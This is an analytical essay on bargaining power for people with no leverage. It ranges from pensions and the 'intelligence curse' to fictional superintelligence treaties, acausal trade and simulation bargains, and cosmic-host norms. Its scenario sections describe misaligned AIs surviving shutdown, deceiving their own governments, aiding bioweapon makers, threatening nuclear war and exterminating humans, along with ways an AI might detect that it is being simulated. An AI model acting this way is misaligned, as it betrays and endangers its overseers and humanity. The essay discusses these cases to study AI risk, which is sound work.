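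### Why pensioners keep their pensions

Public pensions are the best evidence that people can keep their rights after nobody needs their work any more. Most rich countries have paid them to millions of retired people for generations.

The legal right to these payments can be weak. In *Flemming v. Nestor* (1960), the US Supreme Court ruled that workers have no property right to their future Social Security benefits, so Congress can reduce them. Congress has been reluctant to do so. When the program nearly ran out of money in 1983, Congress raised the full pension age from 65 to 67, but the full increase applied only to people born in 1960 or later. People who had already retired mostly faced a six-month delay in a cost-of-living increase and, if they were better off, a new tax on their benefits.

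Pensioners have a good deal of power. In the 2020 US election, 76 percent of citizens aged 65 to 74 voted, compared with 51 percent of those aged 18 to 24. Workers also have selfish reasons to support pensions, since they expect to grow old and many would otherwise have to support their parents.

Greece shows what can happen when pensioners' votes count for less. After 2010 it cut pensions repeatedly to get emergency loans from other governments and international lenders. Greek pensioners couldn't vote out the lenders, who would never depend on a Greek pension themselves.

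H would be in a worse position than the Greeks, because no AI will grow old and become human, and none has human parents to support. An AI might become obsolete, which is the closest equivalent to the aging in Assadi's argument, but it would then want a pension for obsolete AIs rather than for humans. Assadi avoids relying much on human retirement, because people have special norms about the old.

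### When institutions no longer need anyone's work

Pensioners also live among younger people who work, pay taxes and serve in the army. Two works from 2025 discuss what would happen if governments and companies no longer needed those younger people either.

Jan Kulveit and his coauthors, as Mohseni summarizes them, argue that states, economies and cultures have served human interests partly because they relied on human labor and thinking. Automation would remove that reason. Governments and companies could then give less and less attention to what people wanted, without anyone seizing power or breaking a law.

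Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine compare AI to oil. A government that gets its money from oil doesn't need a productive population to tax, so it can neglect schools and hospitals and ignore demands for a say in how it spends the money. They call the equivalent problem with AI the "intelligence curse". A government that could tax AI companies instead of workers might have little reason to keep its citizens healthy, educated or content.

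Assadi's argument is a criticism of this view, although it doesn't name either work. If property is secure because all owners rely on the same rule, owners can keep their income after their work has lost its value. I think this objection is fair, but it covers only people who own something. Someone who has only wages and a vote would still lose the wages and have to hope that the vote continued to count.

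Norway is a more direct counterexample. It found large oil fields in 1969 and became very rich, but its government stayed democratic and kept serving its citizens well. Norwegians had built strong institutions before the oil money arrived, which suggests that people could protect themselves from the intelligence curse if they acted early enough.

But Norwegians also kept actual power. They still worked in every other industry, staffed the police and the army, and could strike or vote the government out. Norway shows that a government can go on serving people whose taxes it no longer needs, but not what would happen if it no longer needed those people for anything.

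## A fictional treaty among superhuman AIs, published in 2026

No country has bargained with superintelligences, so the closest thing to a case study is fiction. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) describes, month by month, how three AIs might come to divide space among themselves, with one of them bargaining for the United States. Its author, Steven Veld, considers these events the most likely given the story's assumptions, and two members of the project broadly agree that they are at least plausible. A scenario shows what its author finds plausible and is not evidence of what would happen, but to write this one Veld had to decide who would get what and why.

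By November 2027 in the story, an American AI called Agent-4 has developed goals that conflict with its developers' goals. The US government has ordered it shut down, but copies survive abroad. Agent-4 is secretly allied with Deep-2, the leading Chinese AI, which is also misaligned. The third AI, Elara-3, belongs to the American company Elaris Labs and looks more trustworthy with further testing.

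### What each side could do without a deal

The US president uses emergency powers to sell Elaris most of the computing power held by Agent-4's former owner. More than 300,000 automated researchers then work to improve Elara-3, and by December the United States has narrowly regained the lead in AI.

Agent-4 looks for a strategy that would help it take over the world or force a deal. It releases copies of itself, and over a dozen countries, including Russia, India and Brazil, start using it. Many governments let it control the targeting of their drones and missiles. It has also helped terrorist groups start making biological weapons. Deep-2 controls much of China's military technology. Neither AI has broken into any country's nuclear command systems. The two AIs put their chance of taking over at only 10 percent, and expect to lose their advantage as the United States uses its computing power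 to improve Elara-3.

In December, Iranian drones hit an Elaris data center, and Russia and China threaten a nuclear response if American AI development continues. Elara-3 advises the White House to negotiate. Agent-4 and Deep-2 are behind many of the threats and have little to lose, which makes the threats harder to ignore than they might normally be. If Agent-4 and Deep-2 do nothing, the United States will soon make them irrelevant, and they value galaxies enough to risk being destroyed for them.

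The two AIs then contact Elara-3 directly. They care little about Earth and will let Elara-3 do as it likes there. Deep-2 gets the rights to 50 percent of space, Agent-4 gets 25 percent, and Elara-3 manages the other 25 percent for the United States and its allies. Deep-2 gets more than Agent-4 because it has more computing power and the trust of China's government, which is far stronger than any of the governments using Agent-4.

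The deal limits Agent-4 to 25 percent and Deep-2 to 50. The remaining quarter is reserved for the United States and its allies, so calling it "humanity's share" overstates who receives it. One reader said that human institutions such as companies and markets would distribute this quarter, but the scenario does not describe how people will distribute it.

### Why the stronger side gets less

Elara-3 and the United States would probably win a war, yet they get only a quarter of space. The AI Futures Project explains that Elara-3 wants to avoid the deaths a war would cause and, being as risk-averse as the people it represents, prefers a smaller share to a chance of losing everything.

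Nash's rule also gives less to a party that dislikes risk. Suppose two parties are dividing 100 units and get nothing if they fail to agree. Normally, each would get 50. If one party considers four times as many units only twice as good, the product of their gains is largest when that party gets 33.3.

The formula for bargaining with threats gives a rough idea of how much the human side would have to fear a war. Treat Agent-4 and Deep-2 as one party, and count their 10 percent chance of taking over as 10 units. If each unit is equally valuable, the human side gets 25 only if its own fallback is −40:

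50 + ½ × (−40 − 10) = 25

Even if the human side won all 100 units in the other 90 percent of cases, it would have to consider the expected death and destruction as bad as losing 130 units. Someone who cares much more about people alive today than about distant galaxies might well consider it that bad.

So Elara-3's loyalty reduces its share of space. An AI that cared only about galaxies could have held out for more by risking the lives of the people it represented.

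### What the human side brings

Computing power is the human side's most important asset. It makes delay dangerous for Agent-4 and Deep-2, because Elara-3 will overtake them if they wait. The United States also has the military strength to win a war and holds much of the hardware that any treaty would need to cover.

Goodwill helps Elara-3 indirectly. Agent-4 and Deep-2 offer it nothing for being honest or kind, but the US government gives it computing power because it seems trustworthy. The government can do this because humans still have computing power to give. Veld counts this human support as one of the main advantages of an aligned AI.

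China is in the opposite position. It has a powerful army, nuclear weapons and data centers, but its AI, Deep-2, is disloyal. Deep-2 uses China's power to win half of space for itself and tells the government only about a public arms-control treaty, while Elara-3 reports the whole negotiation to the White House. China's government later falls, realizing too late that Deep-2 has betrayed it. A loyal representative would have helped China a great deal, because China had so much to bargain with.

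### The two endings of *AI 2027*

Veld's story is a variation on *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), which has two endings where American and Chinese AIs also make a deal.

In the "race" ending, the leading American company keeps developing its AI despite signs that it is misaligned. By 2029, that AI's successor, Agent-5, and its Chinese rival have armed both countries heavily. The two AIs propose that a jointly designed AI, Consensus-1, replace them both. Consensus-1 combines the goals of the two misaligned AIs, although it is officially supposed to want America, China and everyone else to flourish. It gets permission to build factories on more and more land, and in 2030, when the remaining humans are in its way, it kills them all.

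Humans had a formal say throughout this ending. Their governments agreed to the treaty and approved the factories, but they relied on advisers that were working against them.

In the "slowdown" ending, the company shuts Agent-4 down and eventually builds Safer-4, a superintelligence that is loyal to its American overseers. The company has five times as much computing power as its Chinese rival. China's AI, DeepCent-2, secretly admits to Safer-4 that it doesn't care about China and asks for a deal. Safer-4 gets most of the resources in space because it and the United States are more powerful than DeepCent-2 and China. DeepCent-2 will also let Safer-4 overthrow China's government in exchange for a few percent more of those resources. The two AIs don't trust each other at all, but the deal doesn't depend on trust.

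| Ending | Power of the human side's AI when the AIs set the terms | What humans get |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, race | Humans have no loyal AI; misaligned AIs run both countries' weapons | Nothing, and everyone dies |
| *AI 2027*, slowdown | A loyal superintelligence, backed by the stronger country and five times its rival's computing power | Earth and most of space |
| The 2026 scenario | A loyal AI with a narrow lead and more computing power, facing two AIs that could do enormous damage | Earth and a quarter of space |

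Even in the slowdown ending, it isn't clear which humans benefit. A committee of 10 to 20 executives and officials controls Safer-4. Kokotajlo and colleagues think the committee might eventually hand its power to democratic institutions or keep it for good.

Humans have no loyal AI in the race ending, so it can't show whether a loyal but powerless AI would get anything. The other two endings have one, and its share is larger where its rivals are weaker. But these two endings don't confirm each other, because Veld borrowed the treaty-enforcing AI from *AI 2027*. Veld also tried one ending without it and another in which it upheld the interests of many nations, but both ran into problems. Veld was surprised to end up so close to the slowdown ending and does not know whether this reflects "some genuinely interesting feature of reality" or a lack of imagination.

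### Taking away the computing power

Suppose Elara-3 is just as trustworthy and as good at bargaining, but the United States and its allies have lost their data centers. Agent-4 and Deep-2 would no longer be in a hurry. They settled because their chance of taking over was low and would soon fall, but in this case it would probably rise while they waited. Veld writes that they would have taken over if they'd had more time before Elara-3 overtook them. They would have no obvious reason to offer Elara-3 a quarter of space.

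The AIs might not leave humanity Earth either. They gave it up easily in the original deal because they cared little about it. But the AI in the race ending kills humans because they take up space it can use, not because it hates them. Indifference to Earth would protect people only while the AIs didn't need the land or had a reason to go elsewhere.

The United States would still have nuclear weapons, and might get something in return for not using them against the AIs' data centers. Elara-3 would struggle to make that threat believable, since it wants to avoid mass death. The threat would also weaken as the AIs built better defenses. Without nuclear weapons, Elara-3 would be in much the same position as H when the other AIs can make all 100 units by themselves.

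Agent-4 lost its computing power in both America and China, then regained some by offering its services to governments that feared being left behind. Elara-3 could regain computing power the same way, and its honesty might make it more attractive. But it would be competing with an AI that secretly helps criminals so that governments will need its help to fight them. Some humans would also need to have computing power to lend. If the other AIs controlled all of it, Elara-3 would have to persuade those AIs instead.

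### Who would enforce the treaty

The human side can't collect its share of space for decades, and by then the other AIs might be strong enough to withhold it. The three AIs therefore design a new AI, Consensus-1, to enforce both the public arms-control treaty and their secret division of space. Factories spend most of 2028 producing chips that can run only Consensus-1. Meanwhile, governments switch off about 90 percent of the world's AI computing power, and inspectors check that nobody is training new AIs on the rest.

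Kokotajlo and colleagues explain why cheating becomes risky well before all the chips have been replaced. If a country breaks the treaty when 30 percent of its AI infrastructure already runs the enforcer, it will have to fight that 30 percent as well as everything on the other side.

The human side needs leverage until Consensus-1 controls most of the chips, because until then the deal could collapse, and Agent-4 and Deep-2 remain ready to attempt a takeover. Afterward, Consensus-1 would protect the human share even if the United States became much weaker than the others. The scenario's most useful idea for a weak party is that temporary power can secure lasting protection.

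The idea depends on Consensus-1 doing what its designers intended. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's post doubts that it would remain a neutral arbiter under human control, because its decisions would be too complex for human leaders to check and they would end up approving whatever it decided. The commenter expects Consensus-1 to decide that irrational leaders are the main threat to stability, and to give them only the appearance of control.

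Veld gives Consensus-1 the job of enforcing an agreement, which is narrower than the goal of stability that the objection assumes. Consensus-1 can also protect humans' share without obeying them. But even the AIs that design it are not entirely sure they have given it the right goals. Once it runs on most of the world's chips, nobody may be able to correct a mistake, and humans would have the most trouble surviving one because they have the least power of their own.

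Gatlen raises another objection in *AI 2027 response*, asking how the weaker of two AIs could tell whether the stronger one was deceiving it while they built a successor together. The weaker AI might demand a larger share to make up for the risk, and the stronger one might refuse. Gatlen also doubts that two AIs could combine their goals quickly, if at all. That is a bigger problem for the race ending than for a treaty that only divides resources.

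Gatlen suggests a lottery instead. Suppose a fight between Agent-5 and the Chinese AI would destroy both half the time, while Agent-5 would win 40 percent of the time and its rival 10 percent. They could agree to a weighted lottery that deletes one of them, with Agent-5 surviving 80 percent of the time and its rival 20 percent, the same 4-to-1 ratio as their chances of winning a fight. Nash's rule would split the avoided 50 percent chance of mutual destruction equally, adding 25 percentage points to each side's chance of winning, so Agent-5 would survive 65 percent of the time and its rival 35 percent.

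The difference would matter a great deal to a party that could never win. If a fight would destroy both AIs half the time and the stronger one would win the rest, Gatlen's ratio would give the weaker AI nothing, while Nash's rule would give it a 25 percent chance. Under either rule, somebody would have to make sure the loser was really deleted, and Gatlen doesn't know who could.

### Would anyone sign?

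Another commenter on the AI Futures Project's post points out that Agent-4 and Deep-2 would have to prove they had the weapons they had been trying to hide. The United States might destroy the weapons if they revealed too much, but if they revealed too little, Elara-3 might not believe them and would offer less. In the scenario, Elara-3 already suspects most of what they are hiding, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

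The same commenter asks why other countries would sign a treaty in which the United States gives up its lead for no apparent reason. Veld answers that these countries misunderstand what the treaty does, are much less intelligent than the AIs advising them, and have few alternatives to war.

Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, finds the events of Veld's story a bit too fast and too optimistic, although similar things often happen in the group's role-playing exercises. He thinks the United States might have kept racing and won everything, or there might have been a world war. Veld thinks the deal could plausibly collapse, and wrote it as succeeding largely because success was easier to model. The human side could therefore have ended up with all of space or none of it, even with the same three AIs and the same weapons.

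## Bargains with AIs in other possible worlds

The best and worst outcomes of Veld's story might both happen somewhere. The universe may be large enough to contain many civilizations like ours, and on one interpretation of quantum mechanics, history constantly splits into branches in which different things happen. Humans who won could not send anything to humans who lost, but they might be able to give the AIs in the losing worlds a reason to spare people. In such a bargain, called acausal trade, neither party can affect the other, so each acts on a prediction of what the other will do.

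David Matolcsi's *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024) gives the most concrete version of such a bargain. If it works, a representative with no power in its own world could draw on the power of humans in other possible worlds.

### Paying AIs that spare people

Suppose humanity builds an aligned superintelligence and comes to control a large part of the universe. Humanity then runs many simulations of societies that are about to build powerful AI. The simulations have to be good enough to fool an AI that has just become able to take over its world but has not yet built anything much smarter than itself. When a misaligned AI takes over in a simulation, the humans outside watch what it does.

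To pass, the AI has to prevent other dangerous AIs from appearing and otherwise leave people alone. It also has to change its own code so that it will never harm them and will let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. It must do this before it can find out whether its world is a simulation. If it passes, the humans reveal themselves and give it 10 planets in the real universe. If it fails, it can expect at most a server to run on.

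An AI that really has taken over can't distinguish its situation from the simulated ones. By sparing people, it loses one planet if its world is real and gains 10 if its world is a simulation. It can still conquer everything else. As it spreads, it will become more confident that its world is real, because nobody would bother to simulate so much space, but by then it will have made a binding commitment to spare people.

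If s is the chance that the AI is in a simulation, sparing people pays when

s × reward > (1 − s) × cost

With a reward of 10 planets and a cost of 1, s has to be above 1/11, or about 9 percent. If s is 50 percent, the AI expects to gain 5 planets and lose half of one.

An AI that spared Earth could lose much more than one planet, because the fastest way to start colonizing space may be to turn Earth into a factory, which would make it uninhabitable. Matolcsi cites a calculation by the philosopher Toby Ord that a year's delay puts about three galaxies permanently out of reach, or one part in 5 billion of what is reachable now. If aliens are expanding toward us, the loss could be as much as one part in 100 million. In that case, an AI that saw a 10 percent chance of being in a simulation would want more than nine parts in 100 million as its reward. That is still just under one part in 10 million,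 and Matolcsi thinks enough people care about their families' survival to contribute about that much.

The humans running the simulations also influence s. Suppose humans win in 20 percent of worlds and each winning civilization runs 4 simulations. Simulated and real takeovers are then equally common, so s is 50 percent. Running 40 simulations would raise s to 91 percent, but the humans would have ten times as many AIs to reward. The bargain therefore depends on the total that each winning civilization gives the AIs. In this example, the total has to be more than 4 planets for every planet spared, because humans lose four times as often as they win. If they won in only one world in a million, it would have to be about a million planets, which is still a tiny fraction of a universe.

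### Soares's objections

Soares argued against several versions of this idea in 2022. In one, humans ask an AI for half the universe and promise to use their half to simulate the AI many times, giving 1 percent of the universe to the copies that shared. An AI that shares gets 0.5 + 0.01 = 0.51 of a universe. An AI that takes everything gets 1, and the humans never run any simulations. Matolcsi agrees that this fails, which is why he proposes asking for only one planet and compensating the AI with resources from worlds that humans already control.

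Soares also objects that simulators could reward anything. They might reward an AI for pursuing its own goals skillfully, or for making corkscrews. Matolcsi answers that an AI will consider who would bother to simulate Earth at the moment of AI takeover, and that Earth's own descendants are the obvious candidates. This seems right but incomplete, because the AI has to compare all the possible simulators. It will ignore humans if it thinks that simulators who give 11 planets for doing so are as likely as those who give 10 for sparing humans.

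Soares also expects others to compete for whatever the AI has to trade. Simulators and distant aliens who care about humans will also care about many other things, and could spend the same resources on those. The winning humans would also have to deal with many AIs that want different things, such as paperclips or giant gold obelisks. Soares doubts that the winners could work out what had killed people in each losing world. Simulations make this easier, because the humans running one can examine the AI inside it and give it whatever it wants in return.

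Soares suggests that an AI might be able to tell that its world was real by factoring enormous numbers, which would show how much computing power its world contains, or by watching how the stock market reacted to its trades. Matolcsi thinks this objection applies to simulations that people could build today but not to those built by a civilization spanning many galaxies. The plan also treats testing as a failure. An AI that tests first keeps a planet if its world is real and loses 10 if it isn't, so the calculation is the same as before. All this assumes that the AI takes such reasoning seriously, and Matolcsi accepts that it might not.

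The hardest objection to answer is that humans may win too rarely. Someone might give humanity a 20 percent chance of success only because they don't know how difficult alignment is. If it is very difficult, humans might lose in nearly every branch of history that starts from today. Soares points out that if victory required 75 lucky coin tosses, the survivors could trade away everything they had and barely get one star for the humans who lost. Matolcsi replies that the relevant worlds could have diverged from ours 200 years ago and produced more competent civilizations. The winners could also simulate societies less prepared than their own, so that an AI among incompetent humans could not conclude that humans lose everywhere.

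### Rewards and threats

Agents that use logical decision theory supposedly ignore threats, because giving in to one invites more. Soares applies this to a plan in which surviving humans create many copies of an AI that cares only about its own reward signal, and set the signal to zero for every copy that betrays them. Punishing the copies would use up the humans' resources and gain them nothing once the AI had refused. To influence the AI, the humans would have to be willing to punish the copies even while knowing that the punishment wouldn't work.

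The 10 planets are a reward because the AI is no worse off than if humans had never run any simulations. An AI that wants paperclips might well prefer that humans run them.

The distinction is less clear for an AI that cares mainly about its own survival. Matolcsi would guarantee such an AI's survival if it handed power to a successor aligned with humans. It would get a 50 percent chance if it only spared people, and at most 25 percent if it harmed them unnecessarily. Whether the 25 percent offer is a threat depends on whether the AI would rather have no simulated copies than copies that humans will probably switch off.

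### Why a tiny share is different

The difference in how much humans would have to give up helps explain why some commenters accept Soares's argument about half the universe but not about a trillionth of it. To get half a universe from an AI, the winning humans would have to give up at least half a universe, and Soares points out that they could use those resources for good lives in their own world instead. Matolcsi's plan has the same drawback, because humans would give up 10 planets to save one. Matolcsi admits that this is a bad deal for anyone who wants as many good lives as possible and doesn't mind where they are.

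Most people care more about the planet their families live on than about the billionth planet in a distant galaxy. One commenter would choose certain survival for 100 million people, including friends and family, over a 1 percent chance of any outcome, however good. People with these preferences would gladly give up ten planets they hardly need in one possible world to keep Earth in another.

The AI also needs much less reason to give up something tiny. According to one estimate in the discussion, killing everyone would increase an AI's resources by a trillionth to a billionth. If so, a one-in-a-million chance of gaining a thousandth of a universe would be enough reason to spare people.

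Aliens might also offer an AI something in return for preserving humans. *Why ASI might preserve its progenitors* argues that a misaligned superintelligence may have reason to keep humans if it thinks aliens, their AIs or simulators might one day be watching. Soares accepts that an AI might scan human brains and keep the scans in case it met aliens who wanted to buy them. He does not call this a trade between humans and the AI, because humans would be relying entirely on the aliens' compassion.

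Even an AI that accepted the bargain might kill a great many people while taking over. Matolcsi expects it to use weapons of mass destruction if they improve its chance of success, because losing part of a 10-planet reward would matter little to it compared with gaining the rest of the universe.

### Insurance agreed in advance

Humans could also benefit from a more general arrangement. One commenter who debated Soares imagines a society in which every child has a 1 in 10 chance of becoming fabulously rich. At age 10, each child can promise to give up a millionth of that fortune in return for very good health insurance if they don't become rich, and most selfish children would agree to this.

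Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* states the general principle that if several parties dislike risking their wealth, and their risks are not perfectly correlated, some deal to share those risks will be better for all of them than no deal. Its example is the United States and China before an intelligence explosion, when neither knows how things will turn out.

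Civilizations in different worlds can't sign agreements with each other, and a winner who already knows it has won gains nothing in its own world by keeping its side of a bargain. But under some versions of logical decision theory, an agent should follow the policy it would have chosen before it knew which world it was in. Winners who reason this way would keep their side even though they had never promised to, and would expect others like them to do the same.

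Suppose there are two possible worlds with 100 units of resources each. Humans control everything in one and a paperclip maximizer controls everything in the other. The maximizer values every unit equally, in either world. Humans' satisfaction is the square root of the number of units they have, so their first unit is worth much more to them than their hundredth.

If each world is equally likely, humans expect a satisfaction of 5 without a deal, which is the average of 10 and 0. Suppose humans give the maximizer 2 units when they win and receive 1 when they lose. Their expected satisfaction is then 0.5 × √98 + 0.5 × √1, or about 5.45. The maximizer expects 50.5 units instead of 50, so both sides gain. If humans valued every unit equally, as the maximizer does, they would expect 49.5 units instead of 50 and would refuse.

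The price depends on how likely humans were to win:

| Humans' prior chance of power | Units they must give up when they win for each unit they receive when they lose | The most they could receive when they lose |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 100 |
| 10% | 9 | 11.1 |
| 1% | 99 | 1.01 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 0.1 |
| 0% | No price is enough | 0 |

The maximizer only breaks even on these terms, so it would want slightly more. With a 10 percent chance of winning, humans could give up 10 units when they win and get 1 when they lose. Their expected satisfaction would rise from 1 to about 1.85. This gain is larger than at 50 percent because, without insurance, they would end up with nothing more often.

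The bargain requires the maximizer to care about paperclips in worlds it will never see. Matolcsi's simulations avoid this requirement by leaving the AI unsure which world is its own.

Insurance also becomes less attractive when everyone fails for the same reason. Soares compares humanity to a lifelong smoker with a large tumor who wants to join a pool that insures against cancer. The commenter replies that the smoker should have joined at 10, before starting to smoke. Soares answers that this offer holds only if the others don't think too hard about humanity's competence, which should make them suspicious. He expects competent civilizations to find better uses for their resources, such as deals with any AI that rogues in their own society might build.

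The commenter and Soares disagree mostly about how correlated the failures of similar civilizations would be. The commenter thinks that even if alignment is very hard, more than 1 in 1,000 civilizations that look about as competent as ours should keep control of their worlds. Soares works through the case where one in a thousand does. If each survivor gives up a millionth of its resources, and costs and competition reduce that by another factor of a thousand, humanity could expect about a trillionth of the universe. Soares doesn't think this is impossible, but he fears that most of the civilizations in the pool would fail together.

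### The disagreement point between worlds

These bargains involve no talks that a party could walk out of, so it is unclear what a party would get without an agreement. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, studies this problem for agents that cooperate without even simulating each other. Each agent treats its own choice as evidence of what similar agents elsewhere will choose, so it helps them, expecting that they are helping it.

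In one example there are two kinds of agent with different goals. Both goals have diminishing returns, so an agent that divides its resources equally achieves about 71 percent as much for each goal as it could by concentrating on that one. Treutlein takes the disagreement point to be what happens when every agent pursues only its own goal, and applies a version of Nash's rule that gives more weight to the more common kind:

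| How common the two kinds are | Without cooperation | With cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.71 and 0.71 |
| 75% and 25% | 0.75 and 0.25 | 0.92 and 0.39 |

The rarer kind ends up with less but gains more in proportion. It has something to offer because it controls a quarter of the worlds. If it controlled none, its disagreement payoff would be 0 and the other kind would already have 1, so the other kind would lose by giving it any help.

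The gains from cooperation shrink quickly if each kind of agent thinks the other is rare. Cooperation improves their results by 41 percent when each thinks the other makes up half of all agents, but by only about 5 percent when they think the share is a quarter, and 0.6 percent when they think it is a tenth. Treutlein finds a slower decline when returns diminish more sharply. Human desires for a safe home and family may have such sharply diminishing returns, but a paperclip maximizer's desires don't.

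Being left out is as much of a danger here as in ordinary bargaining. In a three-player example, each player gets 3 if nobody cooperates. Two of them can help everyone a lot, but the third can do almost nothing for the others. Under Nash's rule, the first two get 4.33 each and the third gets 5.67. But the first two could get 5 each by cooperating only with each other, leaving the third with 3. A civilization that won in very few worlds would be in the third player's position.

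The others' cooperation can leave a weak party worse off than if nobody had cooperated. In another example, two players get 5 each and a third gets 15 when everyone pursues their own goals, because the third benefits from what the first two do. If those two switch to a compromise worth 8 to each of them, the third gets only 5. Treating 15 as the third player's disagreement payoff would be a mistake, since the others have no reason to provide it. Treutlein suggests assuming instead that the others will reach whichever efficient agreement is worst for the party left out.

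Treutlein also shows that if the players can make threats, as in Nash's 1953 theory, one of them may end up worse off than without cooperation. He doubts that threats should matter when agents in different worlds never communicate, but leaves open which disagreement point is right.

### Norms set by older powers

Perhaps a weak party would not need to bargain for protection if stronger powers already had rules about how to treat the weak. Bostrom (2024) argues in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* that there is probably a "cosmic host", one or more beings whose preferences dominate on the largest scale. They could be ancient civilizations, superintelligences, simulators or gods.

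The host might influence places it can't reach. If an AI there cares about the regions the host does control, the host could predict how the AI would behave and reward it or withhold something in those regions. An AI that expects this has a reason to follow the host's norms. Bostrom thinks a superintelligence would be better than humans at working out these norms and acting on them.

Such norms could help H a great deal if they required AIs to spare the species that built them. But Bostrom writes mainly about what humans and their AIs owe the host. He lists several ways the host might count votes, including one per person, one per civilization, one per joule of available energy, or more votes for the more powerful. He warns humans against insisting on the method that seems fairest to them. If votes follow energy or power, H would again have almost none.

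Bostrom expects the host to like that humans are easier to satisfy than an AI that wants as much as possible. Humans would much rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1 percent chance of 100 galaxies. This makes them good partners for a civilization that controls some resources, but it gives an AI that has already taken everything no reason to return a galaxy unless someone else rewards it for doing so.

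*What can we say about the cosmic host*, a critique from March 2026, lists the many conditions that must hold for the host to matter. Powerful civilizations must exist, reason in a way we would recognize as rational, be able to coordinate, and have lasting preferences about distant places. Those preferences must also give others a reason to comply, and an AI must be able to discover them. Some advanced civilizations might prefer to hide, to leave others alone, or to sleep for billions of years until the universe is cold enough for more efficient computing. Very different minds might also fail to predict each other.

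The critique distinguishes a norm, which persists because many parties expect each other to follow it, from a rule that a stronger party can impose while giving up almost nothing. It calls the second "domination, not a norm". Norms among roughly equal civilizations could leave out the weak, just as a treaty among the AIs in H's world could leave out H.

### Whether this is leverage without power

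I think these bargains still require power, but the power is held elsewhere. The 10 planets come from humans who control planets. In the insurance example, how often humans win limits what they can receive when they lose, and if they never win, they get nothing. A commenter on Matolcsi's post describes such trades as a multiplier on humanity's success: they let humans move some of what they own into worlds where they would otherwise have nothing, but do not increase the total. If aliens or the cosmic host help humanity out of kindness, they hold the power, and their values protect humanity.

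The bargain doesn't require H to have a seat. An AI that expects a reward for sparing humans can spare them without inviting anyone to speak for them, and the people offering the reward can observe a simulated AI directly. H could still make the bargain more likely, because its existence is evidence that humans can build a loyal superintelligence. That would give the AIs in H's world reason to raise their estimate of how often humans win in other worlds. They could also read H's code to estimate whether an AI like H would reward them if it had the power.
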